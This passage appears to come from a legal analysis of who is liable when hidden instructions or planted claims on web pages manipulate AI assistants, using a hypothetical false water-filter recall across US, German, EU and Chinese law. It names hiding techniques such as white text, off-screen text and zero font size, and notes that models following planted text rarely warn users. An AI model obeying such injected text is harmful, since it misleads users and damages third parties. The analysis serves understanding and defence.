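Germany's computer fraud offence is closer in wording. It covers people who influence the result of data processing, with false data or by other unauthorised interference, to make an unlawful gain at someone's expense. The processing itself must directly cause the loss, so the offence suits an attack on an agent that sends money better than one on an assistant whose user reads the answer and then decides what to buy.

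A marketer who hides instructions to recommend their own product is more likely to face a claim for unfair competition. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), the US Lanham Act lets a business sue over false or misleading statements of fact in commercial advertising if they are likely to deceive consumers and harm the business. A claim over a hidden request to call some earbuds the best available would be difficult, because "best" is usually an opinion and consumers never see the request. A competitor would have to persuade the court that the assistant's answer was the advertisement.

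The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices without proving harm to a competitor. Its July 2026 draft policy on AI addresses AI companies that steer their own systems against consumers' expectations, according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026). The general ban on deception still applies to a marketer who manipulates someone else's system.

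German law allows more people to sue. A competitor can demand that an offender stop an unfair practice, remove its effects and pay damages, and trade associations can sue in the public interest (Ottofuelling, 2025). An association could therefore sue a company that plants instructions even if each competitor had lost too little to justify a lawsuit.

Chinese authorities have concentrated on planted claims. *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a national consumer-rights broadcast exposed companies that fabricated promotional material to influence AI answers, and regulators warned of "data poisoning". *AI firms penalized for fake product review scheme* (Jiang, 2026) describes a related case, in which a Hangzhou court ordered two AI service providers to pay a social media platform 100,000 yuan (about $14,700) for unfair competition because their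 services had mass-produced fake product endorsements on the platform. The case was not about instructions to a model.

### Search-engine rules

The clearest bans on injected instructions come from search companies. In July 2024, Microsoft told site owners not to use their pages to attempt prompt injection against the language models Bing uses. A site that breaks the rule may drop in the rankings or disappear from them, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Prompt Injection Added To Bing Webmaster Guidelines* (2024). Search Engine Journal reports that Microsoft later expanded the rule into a full section that also covers its Copilot assistant.

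Google clarified on 15 May 2026 that its existing spam policies apply to AI answers in its search results, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026). Google now lists attempts to manipulate those answers as spam. Its ban on hidden text covers white text on a white background, text positioned off-screen and text with a font size or opacity of zero, all of which people have used to hide injected instructions. Google allows text meant only for screen readers.

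These rules are private conditions for appearing in search results, so they give victims no compensation. They can deter a shop that needs customers from Google, but not a forum visitor, because the penalty would fall on the forum. A visible false article in ordinary prose might not break any of the specific rules, even though someone wrote it to influence AI answers.

A site owner who only forbids reuse is in a different legal position from a marketer or a vandal, because the notice makes no false claim and concerns the owner's own work. EU copyright law gives some of these notices legal force. The owner of online material can stop others from copying it for commercial data mining by reserving that right in a machine-readable form, though lawyers disagree about whether a sentence in ordinary language counts as machine-readable.

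Google bans hidden text only when it is used solely to manipulate search engines, so the ban may not cover such a notice. Microsoft's rule, as first published, has no exception for self-defence. An owner who adds an instruction to print random numbers could therefore break it, although it is hard to see what damages a user could claim for a spoiled summary.

### The host platform

In the United States, a forum's Section 230 immunity for its visitors' posts doesn't end when someone complains. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous user posted advertisements for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing, and listed Kenneth Zeran's telephone number in them. Zeran alleged that AOL was slow to remove them. A federal appeals court held that AOL was immune even if it had known about the posts. A forum would lose this immunity for an injected instruction that it helped create,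 but letting visitors format their comments is unlikely to count as helping. The law also protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith, so the forum takes little legal risk by deleting hidden text.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host is not liable for illegal content it does not know about, but it must act promptly once it finds out to keep this protection. Anyone can send the host a notice that gives the exact address of the content and explains why it is illegal. The host is then treated as knowing about the content if a careful host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. The Act does not oblige hosts to search everything their users post.

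This procedure works badly for hidden instructions. The filter's manufacturer would first learn of the false recall from the assistant's answer or the consumer site's article, and might not be able to tell from either which comment was responsible. If the assistant cites the forum, the manufacturer can report the thread, but a moderator who opens it will see an ordinary discussion of water filters. The manufacturer would have to find the instruction in the page's code and explain it to the moderator.

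Even then, the text may not be illegal. A private person's hidden request to recommend a product, for example, might break no law. The forum could avoid that question by banning hidden text in its terms and removing it for that reason. Even after removal, the assistant may have a stored copy of the page, and deleting the comment does not change the published article.

Automatic removal would suit this problem better. A forum can strip colours, font sizes and positioning from comments so visitors cannot use them to hide text. Invisible characters need more care because some languages and emoji depend on them. For documents, Bush and Gray recommend comparing the text that software extracts with what a reader would see and having a person review any differences, since scanned files and accessibility features contain invisible text for good reasons. Under the Digital Services Act, a host doesn't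 lose its protection merely because it voluntarily looks for illegal content. None of these methods would remove a false recall posted in plain view, but a notice would work better in that case because the moderator could read the text.

### What ChatGPT's designation changes

The Digital Services Act places additional duties on search engines and platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine and the discussion site Reddit as a very large platform (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT is the first generative AI service in this group (Pinsent Masons, *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*). Both services have until January 2027 to comply.

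OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the risks its service poses to, for example, elections and public security, submit to independent audits and give researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) argues that the risk assessment should cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources. Injected instructions and planted claims both affect those steps. The data could also help researchers measure how often assistants retrieve planted text.

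The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. It is unclear how far the new duties extend to the rest of the service. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, gives the example of a local election. A request for a list of the candidates should come under the Act, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not. Vermeulen and Lemoine reply that OpenAI must also assess systems related to its search engine, and that the chat function arguably qualifies. Under Stan's distinction, a question about a filter's safety that sends the assistant to the web counts as search.

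Stan also argues that calling ChatGPT a platform would have implied that its output was other people's material and so helped OpenAI claim a host's protection. The Munich court refused Google that protection for its AI Overview. But the designation doesn't settle who is liable when an answer is false. A company can meet its duty to reduce risks across the whole service and still give a damaging answer about one manufacturer.

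### The publisher

A person who repeats a defamatory statement is normally liable as though they had made it themselves. A newspaper therefore can't avoid liability by attributing its report of the recall to an AI assistant. The rule stops publishers from spreading rumours while disclaiming responsibility for them.

The law makes exceptions for sources that publishers have good reason to trust. Many American courts let a newspaper reprint a story from a reputable news agency if nothing suggests that it is wrong, and German courts have a similar rule. An AI assistant would be a poor candidate for this exception because news agencies employ reporters and editors who are responsible for their copy, whereas assistants' answers about news often have significant problems.

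In the United States, the person suing must also prove fault. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), a case about the recklessness public figures must prove, the Supreme Court wrote that a publisher would probably fail to prove good faith if its story rested wholly on "an unverified anonymous telephone call". The article in the water-filter story also rests on a single anonymous source. The writer didn't know that, because the assistant had removed the signs of where the claim came from, but the writer also never opened the cited thread to check.

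How much checking is reasonable depends on the claim. A product recall is easy to verify with the manufacturer or an official register, and a mistaken report can do serious harm, so a newsroom that publishes one from an assistant's answer alone would struggle to show that it had been careful. Reed and colleagues warn that people assigned to review an AI system's output may begin to approve it automatically, and they expect organisations in regulated industries to prevent this through training and internal procedures. The same precaution makes sense for a publisher, because an editor who must approve every article will catch few errors if they read only for style.

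A business can also become a publisher by putting a chatbot on its website. The tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care to make its chatbot's statements accurate. A shop whose chatbot searches the web and tells a customer about the false recall would face the same question. The shop could not tell the customer to seek compensation from the anonymous visitor instead, though it could try to recover its losses from its supplier.

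### The user

Terms of service usually make users responsible for checking an assistant's output. OpenAI's terms of December 2024 required users to evaluate output for accuracy and not to rely on it as their only source of facts. They also limited OpenAI's liability to the greater of $100 and what the user had paid for the service in the previous year. Business users had to cover OpenAI's costs if their use of the service led someone else to sue OpenAI.

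It is reasonable to ask users to verify a fact before acting on it, but much less reasonable to expect them to detect the injection itself. Bush and Gray suggest selecting all the text in a document to reveal words in a matching colour, but this doesn't reveal text that a page's styling stops the browser from displaying. Models that follow planted text rarely warn the user, and if the text makes a model leave something out, the user has no statement to check.

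Reed and colleagues add that users may never learn of a risk because suppliers keep what they know about it confidential. If a deployer knows how often its assistant follows injected instructions but tells users only to check the output, users have to do the checking without knowing how often to expect a failure.

The terms cannot bind people who never agreed to them, so they would not protect the deployer from a claim by the manufacturer. In Germany, standard terms also cannot exclude liability for gross negligence or for negligent injury to someone's health, and the EU's new Product Liability Directive does not let companies contract out of the liability it imposes.

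A user who repeats an altered answer is legally a publisher too. In the United States, though, Section 230 protects users of online services as well as the companies. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), the California Supreme Court held that a woman was immune for reposting someone else's article in online discussion groups. Someone who posts an assistant's answer word for word could make the same argument. That argument would be strongest if the court regarded the AI company as the answer's author, because the user would then be passing on information that another party provided.

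### Who could sue whom over the water filter

Defamation law differs among EU countries, so this section uses Germany as the European example. The filter's manufacturer has the most to gain from suing, and its chances of success depend on whom it sues.

| Defendant | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| The visitor who hid the instruction | Good if the manufacturer can identify the visitor and prove lost sales | Good if the manufacturer can identify the visitor |
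| The forum | Poor: Section 230 applies | Removal after a valid notice; damages unlikely if it acts promptly |
| The company running the assistant | Unsettled | An injunction is likely if courts follow the Munich ruling; damages require fault |
| The consumer site | Difficult without proof of recklessness | An injunction is likely; damages if the site was careless |

In the United States, the manufacturer would probably sue the visitor for injurious falsehood, the usual claim when a lie concerns a product. It would have to show that the visitor knew the recall was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, and that the lie caused it to lose money. The visitor invented the recall, so identifying them would be harder than proving they knew it was false. The manufacturer could sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order the forum to disclose its records, but many courts first require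 evidence that the claim is sound. If the visitor worked for a rival company, the manufacturer could also try suing the rival under the Lanham Act.

The consumer site would have a better defence. In *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union* (1984), Bose sued the publisher of *Consumer Reports* over an inaccurate description of a loudspeaker's sound. The Supreme Court ruled for the publisher because Bose had not proved that the publisher knew the description was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The writer in the water-filter story believed the assistant, and no settled rule makes trusting an AI system reckless. The manufacturer would have an easier case if the article also accused it of misconduct, such as hiding a danger from customers. That would be defamation, and a company that is not a public figure generally has to prove only negligence.

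German law is stricter about honest mistakes. Someone who spreads a false statement of fact that endangers a business can owe damages if they should have known it was false, and the consumer site could easily have found out. The manufacturer could also obtain a court order against further publication without proving carelessness, which may help it more than damages while the story is still spreading.

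Suing the writer personally would add little, since the consumer site is more likely to be able to pay. The writer and the site could try to recover their losses from the deployer, but its terms would be a serious obstacle in the United States, where they could limit recovery to $100. They could also sue the visitor, if the visitor can be identified.

People who threw away a working filter because of the article are unlikely to recover its price from the consumer site. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia to decide which mushrooms were safe to eat. A federal appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. The filter owners lost much less, and the new European directive doesn't cover that kind of loss.
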